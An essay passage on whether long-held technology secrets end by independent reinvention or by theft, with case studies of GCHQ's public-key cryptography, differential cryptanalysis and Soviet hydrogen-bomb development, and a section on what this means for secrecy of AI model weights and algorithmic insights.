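# Do long-held technology secrets end by independent reinvention or by theft?

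## The claim, and the ways a technology secret can end

A technology secret is a working method or design that its holder keeps from rivals who would use it if they had it. One example is public-key cryptography, a way to send coded messages without first sharing a secret key. British government cryptographers held this secret in the 1970s until academics who knew nothing of their work also discovered it. According to the traditional account, smugglers took silk-making out of China.

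A common view is that most such secrets end as the British one did, with a rival working out the technology, and that theft plays little part. These are two claims, and they need different evidence.

The strong form of the claim is that reinvention ended most long-held technology secrets. One can test this by counting how the known cases ended. The weak form is that reinvention would have ended these secrets soon even without theft. A case that ended in theft can still support the weak form if a rival was already close to the answer. What counts as "soon" depends on the technology. Another five years of secrecy would have made little difference to the history of silk, but five years is a long time in AI.

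One form of the claim can hold while the other fails, as a small calculation shows. The hazard rate is the chance per year that an intact secret ends in a given way. Suppose this rate is *r* for reinvention and *t* for theft, both rates are constant, and nothing else can end the secret. Reinvention then ends a share *r*/(*r* + *t*) of all secrets, and without theft a secret would last 1/*r* years on average. If *r* is 2% and *t* is 1%, reinvention ends two secrets in three, so the strong form holds, but the weak form fails because reinvention would take fifty years on average without theft. If *r* is 20% and *t* is 40%, theft ends two secrets in three, so the strong form fails, but the weak form holds because even perfect security would keep a secret for only five years on average.

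The US Supreme Court lent support to the weak form in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974). The Court had to decide whether state trade-secret laws undercut the federal patent system, which gives inventors a temporary monopoly in return for publishing. The majority held that they did not, partly because even if an inventor kept a discovery secret, there was "a high probability that it will be soon independently developed". It relied on studies of multiple discovery, in which several people find the same thing separately. Those studies covered discovery in general, and the Court gave no count of secrets that rivals had tried to uncover.

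The facts of the case, if anything, point the other way. Harshaw Chemical began growing synthetic crystals for radiation detectors in 1949. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow a 17-inch crystal, which no one else had done. Bicron, a competitor that former Harshaw employees had formed or later joined, started up in August 1969 and had grown a 17-inch crystal by April 1970, taking eight months to do what had taken Harshaw seventeen years. Still, Bicron succeeded less than four years after Harshaw, which is too short a time to tell whether an outsider would have developed the process independently.

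A few years earlier, a task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, had reached a similar view of secrecy. Its members, who included the physicist Edward Teller, offered what they called a guess that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average. They advised against relying on more than one year of secrecy for anything vital. They named independent discovery and clandestine disclosure together as causes, so their figure doesn't show how often each one ends a secret.

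Even so, the guess creates a problem for the weak form. If secrets last five years on average, the combined hazard rate is about 20% a year, and only about one secret in nine survives for ten years (0.8 to the tenth power is 0.11), so long-held secrets are unusual. Rivals wanted them and failed to find them for a decade or more, which suggests that the hazard of reinvention was low, at least at first. Applying the weak form to such secrets means believing that the hazard rose later, because more rivals joined the search or because other discoveries made the missing step easier. That is quite possible, and the Supreme Court had something like it in mind when it wrote of the "ripeness-of-time" theory of invention. But one has to show it case by case, by examining how close the rivals were when the secret got out.

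### Eight endings

A technology secret can end in any of these ways:

- Independent reinvention: a rival reaches the same capability by its own work, without the holder's information about how it is done.
- Prompted reinvention: a rival works out the method itself, but knows that the thing exists, or has a hint or a sample.
- Theft: a rival acquires the method from the holder against its will, through spies, intrusion or copied documents.
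- Defection: the method leaves with people who knew it and now work for a rival.
- Reverse engineering: a rival works out the method by studying the finished product.
- Voluntary disclosure: the holder publishes the method, licenses it or gives it away.
- Obsolescence: something better comes along, and rivals stop wanting the secret.
- Outright loss: the holder forgets the method, or its last practitioners die, before any rival has it.

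Both independent and prompted reinvention count as reinvention for the purposes of the claim, but the difference matters because knowing that a problem has a solution helps a rival find one. The Court noted in *Kewanee* that once an invention is in public use, competitors learn that a solution exists and may make an extra effort to find it. Rivals of a firm with a secret manufacturing process nearly always know that a solution exists, since they can buy the goods. Rivals who don't even suspect that the invention exists are much rarer, and reinvention by one of them is stronger evidence for the view that discoveries come when their time is ripe.

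American trade-secret law classifies the endings by fairness. It allows independent invention and reverse engineering, and it forbids theft, wiretapping and sometimes even aerial photography. For a historian of secrets, it is more useful to sort the endings by where the rival's information came from. In theft and defection it came from the holder, so both count against the claim, even though a defector may have stolen nothing that a court would recognise. In reinvention, rivals worked out the information for themselves. Reverse engineering is best counted separately, because the rival does the thinking but works from the holder's product. A case counts as reverse engineering if the rival got the method by taking apart or analysing a sample, and as prompted reinvention if the rival used the sample only as a target to match.

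### Rules for dating and sorting cases

Comparing cases across several centuries requires a few fixed rules. The most important is that a secret ends when the first rival has the working capability. Rumours, official announcements and stolen drawings that nobody can yet use do not end it. According to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a short biography of one of the academics, the British government did not disclose its public-key work until 1997, but by then outsiders had had working methods for about twenty years. Later rivals do not change the date, but how they got the capability is evidence about the weak form.

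A secret is "long-held" if at least ten years passed between the holder getting the technology to work and the first rival doing so. Ten is a round number, chosen to exclude mere head starts, where rivals were already on their way. This rule excludes some famous examples, including Harshaw's 17-inch crystal and British public-key cryptography, which its holder had working less than four years before outsiders did. These cases don't count as long-held secrets, but they are good evidence of how quickly reinvention can come.

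If a rival had both a serious programme of its own and stolen papers, and the evidence does not show which it needed, the case is mixed and counts for neither side. Forcing such cases into one category risks error because the surviving evidence is skewed towards reinvention. People who reinvent something usually say so, and often publish, while thieves keep quiet. The *Kewanee* majority also noted how hard it can be for a holder to discover or prove that a secret has leaked. Some endings that look like reinvention were therefore probably something else. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a holder who sees a rival catch up has good reason to suspect a spy.

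### The idea, the recipe and the skill

A single date for the end of a technology secret can leave out a lot, because most such secrets have at least three parts, which can reach a rival years apart and by different routes. The first is the idea, which may be only the knowledge that something is possible and roughly why. The second is the recipe, the steps or design that make it work. The third is the skill to carry out the recipe, much of which is tacit knowledge that practitioners have but cannot fully write down.

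The holder of a secret can also acquire its parts years apart. James Ellis, who had the original idea at the British agency, recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he proved in 1970 that such a system could exist. By his own account his number theory was weak, so he left the practical side to others. His colleague Clifford Cocks wrote down a workable method in November 1973, so for almost four years the agency had an idea to protect but no recipe. Skill hardly mattered in this case, because a competent mathematician could use the recipe after reading it.

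Manufacturing is different. Everyone in Harshaw's trade knew that crystals could be grown and that larger ones would be useful. Harshaw had a collection of procedures for purifying the raw materials and for growing and encapsulating the crystals, together with people who had practised them. Even the District Court, which heard the witnesses, had to assess the claimed secrets one by one, and it barred Bicron from using 20 of the 40.

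The Defense Science Board based its advice to the Pentagon on this difference. It thought that nobody had ever kept a truly important discovery secret, and gave as an example the fact that an atomic bomb can be made to work. It saw much more point in protecting detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, and recommended leaving basic research and most early development open. If the panel was right, ideas get out early and often, while recipes and skills stay secret longer. Under the rule about working capability, a secret ends when a rival gets the last of these parts. By then the rival may have reinvented the idea, stolen the recipe and hired people with the skill, which would make it a fully mixed case.

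### Why the question matters for AI

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have two main kinds of technical secret. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever has them can run it. Algorithmic insights are techniques or know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train or run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, explains that a thief might prefer weights because they are useful at once, or insights because they can improve one generation of models after another. An insight alone gives the thief nothing to run, and applying it takes computing power, data and engineers.

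Reinvention applies mainly to insights, because a rival would not arrive at another company's weights independently. It would train its own model to a similar standard, which requires the insights. A rival can also take a shortcut called distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. This can pass on some of the other model's abilities without access to its weights. Distillation is closest to reverse engineering because the rival works from the product, although it may gain much of the capability and learn little of the method.

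Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "shelf life" for the time an insight stays valuable to those who have it. The shelf life ends when something better replaces the insight or another party discovers it independently. They expect shelf lives to range from a few weeks to some years. If the typical shelf life is near the low end, secrecy alone cannot keep a developer far ahead.

The AI literature treats the size of a developer's lead as a high-stakes question. A lead is how long a developer has a capability before its nearest rival does. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, sets the bar at "complete world domination" and adds that what would suffice depends on the period. A large lead could also help with safety. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*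 cites a model of technological races in which a leader who feels secure can spend more on safety, and notes that spies tend to shrink the lead.

One well-known argument that a single project could pull away from the rest relies heavily on secrecy. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, imagined many projects that all draw on the same public innovations while each hoards its own. The project with the largest hoard is ahead, even though the others together innovate faster. If progress ran ten to a hundred times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, he argued, a lead of between about four months and three years might be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. He listed three ways hoarded innovations get out: leaks, spies, and sale or use in a form others can copy. He did not list independent rediscovery, which shrinks the leader's advantage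 if it happens soon, even when nothing leaks.

Others have focused almost entirely on theft. Situational Awareness' *Lock down the labs*, an essay from 2024, warned that American developers would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within one to two years, and that the United States would lose its lead unless they tightened security very soon. The warning assumes that China would not quickly make most of those breakthroughs itself. In a set of slides, Nick Bostrom (2017), a philosopher who writes on advanced AI, suggested with question marks that the leading developer might be a couple of years ahead of its nearest follower if developers keep their work secret and share little, and a few months ahead if they share more.

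Suppose that theft and reinvention have equal hazard rates for a particular insight, and that a rival obtains it after one year on average. Perfect security would extend that average to two years but no further, because rivals would still be able to reinvent the insight. The Defense Science Board made much the same point about weapons in 1970, warning that any lead from secrecy would be temporary unless each advance was followed by another.

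## Public-key cryptography: found in secret, then found again in public

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a key, the secret setting that determines how a cipher scrambles a text. They also needed a safe way to deliver the key, such as a courier. If every pair of users in a network has its own key, *n* users need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys. *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* (Diffie, 1988) gives the totals as about 5,000 keys for a hundred users and half a million for a thousand.

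A network needs fewer keys if each user shares one with a central office, which then supplies keys for individual conversations. But a burglary or a court order at that office could expose every conversation. Two strangers with no courier and no trusted office in common seem unable to communicate secretly, because if they had a safe way to send a key, they could use it to send the message.

### The secret discovery at GCHQ

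Demand for secure communications grew rapidly in the 1960s, while handling the keys remained slow manual work, according to *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008). Early in 1969, the British military asked James Ellis to look into the problem, according to *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (Singh, 1999), an extract from *The Code Book*. Ellis worked in the communications-security branch of Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's signals-intelligence agency in Cheltenham. The military would have been pleased with a 10% saving on key distribution, but Ellis asked whether the sender and recipient needed to share a secret at all.

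Ellis recalled being persuaded by a wartime Bell Telephone report that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The author, whose name he never learned, proposed that the recipient of a telephone call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the recipient would know exactly what he had added and could subtract it. Because the recipient takes part in the scrambling, the caller doesn't need to know anything about the noise.

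Ellis (1970), in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, then proved that a digital system could have the same property. He treated a cipher as an enormous look-up table. The recipient picks a random number *k*, looks it up in a first table and openly sends the result, *x*. The sender uses *x* to choose a column in a second table, which gives every possible message a scrambled equivalent, and sends back the scrambled message, *z*. The recipient then looks up *k* and *z* together in a third table and finds the original message. An eavesdropper may own copies of all three tables, but without *k* he has to search a column of about 2^100 entries. Nobody could build such tables, but Ellis only needed to show that the idea involved no contradiction, and that some manageable mathematical function might therefore do the same job.

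GCHQ's experts accepted the proof but searched for the function for more than three years without finding it. In September 1973 the agency hired Clifford Cocks, who had been studying number theory. About six weeks later his mentor, Nick Patterson, told him about the puzzle as a curiosity, and by Singh's account Cocks solved it in half an hour. He wanted an operation that was easy to do and hard to undo, and multiplying two large primes was the obvious candidate for a number theorist. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he credited his success partly to Patterson's mathematical description of the problem and partly to not knowing how many people had already tried.

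Malcolm Williamson, an old school friend of Cocks who had also just joined GCHQ, heard about the scheme and didn't believe it. He spent five hours looking for a flaw and came up with a second method instead. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) describes this method, in which the sender raises a message to a secret power and the recipient raises the result to another. The sender then undoes the first power and the recipient undoes the second, which leaves the message. It works like sending a box back and forth while each person attaches a padlock and later removes it.

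Williamson later found a simpler scheme, which gives both people the same number to use as a key. They openly agree on a base and a prime, say 2 and 11, and keep only the remainder after dividing each result by 11 (written "mod 11"). One secretly picks 3 and sends 2^3 mod 11, which is 8. The other secretly picks 4 and sends 2^4 mod 11, which is 5. The first computes 5^3 mod 11, the second computes 8^4 mod 11, and both get 4. An eavesdropper sees the 8 and the 5, but nobody knew a quick way to recover the secret powers when the numbers were large enough.

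### The public discovery

Whitfield Diffie began thinking about secure telephone calls in 1965, when a friend told him, wrongly, that the US National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, encrypted the calls inside its own building. He recalled this in *Q&A*, a joint interview with Martin Hellman in Communications of the ACM. Around 1970, a paper on electronic commerce by the computer scientist John McCarthy also got him thinking about how to sign a digital document when anyone can copy a digital signature perfectly.

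In May 1975 Diffie saw that a trap-door one-way function would solve both problems. A one-way function is easy to compute and very hard to reverse, and a trap door is a secret that makes reversing it easy. Anyone can scramble a message with such a function, but only the owner of the secret can read it. The owner can also sign a document by running the function backwards, and everyone else can check the signature by running it forwards.

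Like Ellis in 1970, Diffie and Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, now had the idea but no function to carry it out. They wrote a paper in December 1975 and sent copies around. One copy put them in touch with Ralph Merkle, who had been working on half of the problem since taking a computer-security course at Berkeley in autumn 1974. He had dropped the course after his instructor could not understand his proposal.

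Merkle's method was crude but offered some security. One person sends the other a million small puzzles, each with a key hidden inside. The other solves one puzzle and uses its key to encrypt a standard test message, and the first person tries the million keys until one fits. An eavesdropper has to solve about half the puzzles to find the key. Diffie estimated that, at ten thousand trials a second, each step would take the two users about a minute, while the eavesdropper would need about a year.

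One morning in May 1976, Hellman found a much better method, the exchange of powers that Williamson had also found, now called Diffie–Hellman key exchange. He and Diffie added it to "New Directions in Cryptography", which appeared that November. The paper reached the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the autumn, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman set out to build the full trap-door system that it described but did not supply. For several months Rivest proposed schemes and Adleman attacked them. They succeeded in the spring of 1977 with the system now known by their initials, RSA. Diffie dates this to May, but Ellis's references include an MIT memo on the system dated 4 April.

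### The two schemes side by side

RSA and Cocks's scheme use the same trap door. Take the primes 7 and 11, which are far too small for real use. The recipient publishes their product, *n* = 77, and keeps the primes secret. Suppose the message is 2.

In Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, the sender raises the message to the power *n* and keeps the remainder after division by *n*:

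2^77 mod 77 = 18

To undo this, the recipient uses the primes to calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. A number raised to a power gives back the same number, mod 77, whenever the power is one more than a multiple of 60. The recipient therefore needs an exponent that, multiplied by 77, gives such a power. The answer is 53, because 77 × 53 = 4,081 = 68 × 60 + 1:

18^53 mod 77 = 2

Cocks himself used a shortcut that gives the same answer from two smaller calculations, one for each prime: 18^3 mod 11 = 2 and 18^5 mod 7 = 2. Either way, the eavesdropper cannot read the message unless he can factor 77 into 7 and 11. Factoring 77 is trivial, but Cocks estimated that factoring a general *n* would take about *n*^(1/4) steps, or some 10^50 for a 200-digit number.

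In RSA, the recipient also chooses and publishes the exponent for encryption. If it is 7, the sender computes:

2^7 mod 77 = 128 − 77 = 51

The exponent that undoes this is 43, because 7 × 43 = 301 = 5 × 60 + 1:

51^43 mod 77 = 2

Cocks's scheme is the special case of RSA in which the exponent equals *n*. Ellis called the differences superficial, though he granted that a free choice of exponent lets users pick one for which encryption takes little computation.

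This difference proves very little about whether RSA was independent, because a competent mathematician with Cocks's short note could have generalised it quickly, and a thief would have had a motive to. The resemblance doesn't prove copying either. Diffie observed in 1988 that the public-key systems that still looked both practical and secure were all closely related, so two groups that succeeded were likely to reach similar answers. Stronger evidence would be a shared choice that the mathematics doesn't require. Cocks's use of *n* as the exponent was one such choice, and it would have been a reason for suspicion if the MIT group had used it too.

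### Was there a leak?

The two groups took quite different routes, which is better evidence. GCHQ had the factoring scheme first and the exchange of powers second, while the academics found them in the opposite order. Anyone who had seen Cocks's note could have published something like RSA in 1975, but Diffie and Hellman thought such a system would be quite hard to build and put off trying. Merkle then built a different system on the knapsack problem, which involves finding which items from a set add up to a given total. Ellis admitted that GCHQ had not anticipated this system, and Shamir broke its basic version in 1982. Schneier (1998) pointed out in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that Diffie had reached the whole idea through digital signatures, which GCHQ did not have.

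The academics also found their one-way functions without espionage, through colleagues at Stanford. John Gill had suggested exponentiation, and Donald Knuth had suggested multiplying primes.

A leak was possible, because GCHQ shared Cocks's idea with allied agencies. The NSA had Williamson's 1974 paper by October 1976, when one of its officials, Andrew Arenth, assessed the damage in a memo with the subject line "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret". Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article for the NSA's history centre, describes the memo and calls the academics' disclosure coincidental. Some talk did get out eventually. When GCHQ's work became public in 1997, Blaze's *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (1997) noted that he had already heard intelligence people use the term "non-secret encryption". Campbell's *Going to war over prime numbers* (1999) quoted the cryptographer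 Bruce Schneier on anecdotes of ideas passing between secret and public cryptography in both directions. But nobody has traced any such talk to Stanford or MIT before 1977.

Diffie seems to have heard the rumour only in the early 1980s. In September 1982 he went to Cheltenham and asked Ellis outright how he had invented public-key cryptography. Ellis reported to his superiors that he had denied it. In Singh's version, Ellis murmured, "you people did much more with it than we did".

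The agencies' private view is stronger evidence than these recollections. *Some bits from the 1981 NSA COMSEC Guide* (Bartl, 2015) quotes from a then-secret 1981 NSA history. The history's author told NSA staff that the academics had arrived at the same idea as a British colleague "by coincidence". The author had no need to protect the academics' reputation in an internal history, and the NSA had good reason to look for a culprit, though it could still have missed one.

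The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, said that his agency had also discovered the method, a decade before the academics did, though Diffie noted that it never offered public evidence. In 1993 Jim Frazer, a retired senior NSA official, traced the invention to a 1962 presidential memorandum on locks for nuclear weapons. The secret history of 1981 makes this hard to believe, since it credits the British and describes the NSA as having studied the idea ever since. In 2021 the NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* honoured the three British cryptographers for the discovery.

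Historians could also doubt GCHQ's claim for a while, because Campbell reported in 1999 that it had put its papers on the web but would not show the originals. Arenth's memo removes much of this doubt, since an American official was discussing Williamson's paper in 1976. GCHQ released two of Ellis's 1970 papers in 2016, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*, and a scan of Ellis's typed report with its SECRET markings is now public.

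The evidence that GCHQ came first is weakest for the simple exchange of powers. *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson 1976), Williamson's earliest released account of it, is dated 10 August 1976, about three months after Hellman's discovery. Williamson described the note as much delayed, and Ellis insisted that Williamson had thought of the scheme long before. That is plausible, because Williamson's 1974 method relied on similar mathematics, but GCHQ's priority here depends on memory. GCHQ could conceivably even have got the idea from Stanford. Ellis was already following Diffie and Hellman's work, and wrote in July 1976 that they had little idea how to put their concept into practice, although Hellman had by then known how for two months.

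### Why GCHQ made little use of it

Cost was the main obstacle. Ellis had wanted to save money on keys, but Cocks told Chalkdust that his own method would have needed special hardware and still been very slow. GCHQ looked into it seriously and decided it was too expensive, which Cocks thought was correct at the time. Williamson's improved version would have taken a minicomputer about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key.

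GCHQ and the NSA also doubted that the method was safe. Williamson admitted in 1976 that he had "come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption", because he could not prove that his scheme was hard to break. The NSA's history describes the same worry about factoring. Few people had ever had a practical reason to look for a fast method, so the failure to find one was weak evidence that none existed. The history also lists practical drawbacks. A sender could not decrypt his own message to check it, and anyone who lost his primes would expose every message he had ever received.

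Secrecy made such doubts harder to settle. Williamson wrote that he lacked the background in complexity theory to read two of the papers he cited, and Campbell observed that an academic in his position could have asked experts anywhere in the world. Few people within the allied governments could use the idea. Campbell reported that a leading American designer of equipment for verifying arms-control treaties first heard of it from *Scientific American* and started work at once.

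After the academics had published, GCHQ's remaining secret was little more than that it had made the discovery first. Williamson wanted to go public to block Diffie and Hellman's patent application, but his managers refused. According to LinuxSecurity's summary of an interview with Cocks and GCHQ's former chief scientist, the agency kept the discovery secret to hide how closely it worked with the NSA. Managers considered a release in 1984 but dropped the idea when *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a retired intelligence officer, embarrassed the government. In 1997 Cocks was due to speak about RSA at a conference, where someone might ask whether he had invented it. Ellis died on 25 November that year. GCHQ put Ellis's history on the web in December, and Cocks told the story in his talk on 18 December.

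### Differential cryptanalysis

Another cryptographic secret from the same years lasted much longer. In 1975 the US government proposed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher IBM had designed, as a national standard. An NSA team had analysed IBM's submissions the year before, according to Johns Hopkins APL (2023). Neither the government nor IBM explained the design choices, and Diffie and Hellman suspected that the NSA had deliberately left the cipher weak enough to break.

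Part of the explanation was differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers. The attacker encrypts many pairs of texts that differ in a chosen way and compares how the results differ. Differences that appear more often than expected by chance reveal information about the key, and with enough pairs the attacker can work out the key. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the S in RSA, published the method around 1990. They also found that DES resisted it surprisingly well and that small changes to the design would have made DES much weaker.

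In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained that the designers had known about the attack by 1974 and had strengthened DES against it. They kept quiet after consulting the NSA, because explaining their reasons would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. As with GCHQ's work, outsiders know of the earlier discovery only because someone who held the secret chose to disclose it.

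Anyone could have tried to work out from DES's design which attack it resisted, but apparently nobody succeeded for about fifteen years. Biham and Shamir found the attack themselves, so this counts as independent reinvention. If the NSA already had the method before 1974, IBM had reinvented it too, though IBM was hardly a rival, since it agreed to keep the method secret.

The table dates each secret from its discovery by the holder to the first outsider known to have it.

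| Secret | Holder | First known outsider | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of sending secure messages without a shared key | Ellis, January 1970 | Merkle, autumn 1974 | Nearly 5 years |
| A practical method of any kind | Cocks, November 1973 | Hellman, May 1976 | 2½ years |
| The factoring scheme | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, spring 1977 | About 3½ years |
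| The simple exchange of powers | Williamson, after January 1974 | Hellman, May 1976 | Less than 2½ years, if GCHQ was first |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, about 1990 | About 16 years |

If Merkle's puzzles count as a practical method, the second figure falls to about one year. Soviet cryptographers may have discovered or stolen any of these earlier. According to the NSA's history, they published practically nothing about how they protected their communications.

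Only differential cryptanalysis passes the ten-year test for a long-held secret. It probably lasted longer partly because so few people outside governments were studying cryptography. Hellman (2002), in *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography*, recalled that when he took up the subject, most of his colleagues told him he was crazy to compete with the NSA's budget. Public-key cryptography brought many more people into the field. In 1979 Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, warned colleagues that the agency's lead would erode as others discovered and spread ideas that only it had known. About eleven years later Shamir, whom the public-key problem had drawn into cryptography, helped bear out that warning when he and a colleague rediscovered differential cryptanalysis.

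## Thermonuclear weapons: five states and a dispute over hints

Unlike the academics who reinvented public-key cryptography without knowing that a British agency already had it, the states that followed the United States in building hydrogen bombs knew they were following. President Truman announced in January 1950 that American work on such a bomb would continue, and nobody could hide the later explosions. The other states lacked the staged principle, in which a fission bomb (the kind dropped on Japan) sets off a separate stage of fusion fuel. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found it early in 1951 at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. By August 1968, all five states that had tested fission bombs had also tested staged ones.

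| State | First fission test | First working staged weapon | Time between the two | Time after the American staged test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | 7 years 3 months | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 22 November 1955 | 6 years 3 months | 3 years |
| Britain | October 1952 | 8 November 1957 | 5 years 1 month | 5 years |
| China | October 1964 | 28 December 1966 | 2 years 2 months | 14 years |
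| France | February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 8 years 6 months | Nearly 16 years |

Some of these dates depend on which test is counted. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested what its government called a hydrogen bomb. The bomb got about a fifth of its energy from fusion, but it is not counted here because it had only one stage. Counting it would cut the Soviet lag to less than ten months, a figure that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) called conventional wisdom and rejected. China's entry is a low-power test of the principle. Western historians usually prefer the full-power test of 17 June 1967, which would make the Chinese interval two years and eight months, still the shortest of the five.

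Under the rule about working capability, the American secret ended in November 1955, three years after the first American test, so it was not long-held. But China and France did not have the principle until more than a decade after that test, and how they got it is evidence for or against the weak form of the claim.

### What Klaus Fuchs passed on

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, spied for the Soviet Union and helped it copy the American fission bomb. In April 1946, two months before he left Los Alamos, he attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb. He confessed in January 1950, about a year before Teller and Ulam thought of the staged principle, so he cannot have passed on the principle itself. The dispute is about whether he passed on parts of it.

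Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos during the war, thought that Fuchs had given the Soviets nothing but mistakes. In a secret 1952 memorandum, parts of which Hirsch and Mathews (1990) published in *The H-Bomb*, Bethe wrote that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong". Teller replied that the successful design was only a slight modification of ideas from 1946. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, explain that both men had a political stake in the answer. Teller's account implied that the colleagues who had resisted his project, above all J. Robert Oppenheimer, had squandered an American lead, while Bethe's implied that they had been sensible.

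Evidence from Russia has since shown that Bethe was too confident. In May 1946 Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann filed a secret patent that contained one ingredient of the later design. De Geer (2018), in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, recalls a 1996 conference near Moscow at which Vladimir Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence chief, said he had collected the documents from Fuchs in London on 13 March 1948. Barkovsky also showed sketches from the patent.

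The Soviet designers made little use of Fuchs's ideas. German Goncharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb and later helped to open its archives, describes a status report from December 1950 in *The Race Accelerates*. The designers had chosen a simpler arrangement, kept Fuchs's version as a backup and never analysed it. The Americans, who had the same patent, began to study it harder in October 1949 and based a 1951 test device on it. Teller drew on that device in his work with Ulam. The patent led to the staged principle only in the American programme, which worked on it, and even there it took almost five years.

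Fuchs's reports had a clearer effect on Soviet leaders. In 1948 the leaders took his information as proof of an intensive American effort and set up a second group of theorists, which included Andrei Sakharov. Within months Sakharov had invented the single-stage design that the Soviet Union tested in 1953. In January 1949 he suggested using an extra fission bomb to help set it off, though he didn't know how to make that work. Even so, the government didn't order a hydrogen bomb until after Truman's announcement, when it did so within four weeks. Goncharov concludes in *Thermonuclear Milestones* (1996) that espionage helped the early Soviet work but that many of the important ideas were Soviet.

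### Did fallout give the secret away?

Hirsch and Mathews proposed another source, the radioactive debris from American tests. Debris drifts far from the test site and carries traces of the conditions inside the explosion. An American committee chaired by Bethe had used debris from the Soviet test of August 1953 to conclude that the bomb was not a staged weapon. Vannevar Bush, a senior government science adviser, had tried to postpone the first American thermonuclear test, and later testified that he was sure the test had helped the Soviets.

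When Hirsch and Mathews asked Bethe whether debris from the 1952 test could have helped the Soviets, he agreed that it "definitely" could have, and said he would expect them to need about three years afterwards. In Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*, Hirsch said Bethe seemed to have been waiting 35 years for the question.

This shows that the Soviets had an opportunity. Hirsch and Mathews admitted they did not know whether anyone had taken it, and the records Goncharov later described make it unlikely that anyone did, at least for the 1952 test. A month after that test, Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet nuclear project, demanded every effort on the single-stage bomb. In November 1953 the government ordered a more powerful version of it. In January 1954 Sakharov and Yakov Zel'dovich, who led the other group of theorists, wrote a memo about a two-stage weapon that still lacked the crucial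 step. Designers who had found the answer in the debris would probably not have spent those fourteen months this way. According to Wellerstein and Geist, even after Soviet scientists had their own staged design, they weren't sure that American bombs worked on the same principle.

A Russian physics journal printed a translation of Hirsch and Mathews in 1991 to provoke the Soviet designers into giving their side. Five years later, after the authorities had relaxed some restrictions, Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov did so in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996). Yuli Khariton, scientific head of the Soviet weapons centre from 1946 to 1992, insisted that the hydrogen bomb was Soviet work. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he also acknowledged that the first Soviet fission bomb was a copy of the American one, which makes his claim about the hydrogen bomb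 more credible.

### Spring 1954

The Soviet designers found the missing step in March and April 1954. Goncharov, who was there, thinks an American test prompted them. On 1 March the United States set off a bomb of about 15 megatons, almost forty times as powerful as the Soviet bomb of the previous August. The Soviets had just abandoned their oldest design as unworkable, and they increasingly doubted that a single-stage bomb could become much more powerful. That left two-stage designs, and if Goncharov is right, the American test revealed only that an efficient method existed.

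Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, named after Sakharov's term for the discovery, objects that there is no evidence that anyone in the Soviet project noticed the difference in power at the time. It suggests that Sakharov found the principle himself and explained it to Zel'dovich, who then recognised what he had overlooked in Fuchs's report six years earlier and supplied some details from it. This would explain why Sakharov claimed sole credit in his memoirs for his earlier design, but wrote that several people had apparently reached the Third Idea at the same time.

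Others suspect a second spy. Lev Feoktistov, a member of Zel'dovich's group, thought the discovery was too sudden to be entirely Soviet. He said that no drawings or accurate data had come from outside, but a few words from a well-placed source would have been enough for men as able as Sakharov and Zel'dovich. Thomas Reed, a former American weapons designer, and Danny Stillman, a former head of intelligence at Los Alamos, blamed an unnamed Los Alamos scientist, by then dead, in a book. The Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009) reported that Stillman had taken his suspicions to the FBI in the 1990s without result, and that historians found the case sketchy but worth investigating.

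Wellerstein and Geist have a good argument against a second spy. Sakharov became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident, and the security services would have liked to discredit him. If they had stolen his most famous invention for him and could prove it, they would probably have done so by now. They might have kept quiet to protect a source, but that reason weakens with every decade.

No document from those few weeks establishes who thought of what, because, according to Goncharov, the work moved too quickly for anyone to write one. The Soviet Union had both a large programme and a stolen document containing part of the answer, and nobody can show whether it needed the document, so the case is mixed. Prompted reinvention seems to fit the records best, because the Soviets had the document for six years before any of them saw how it could be used.

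### Britain

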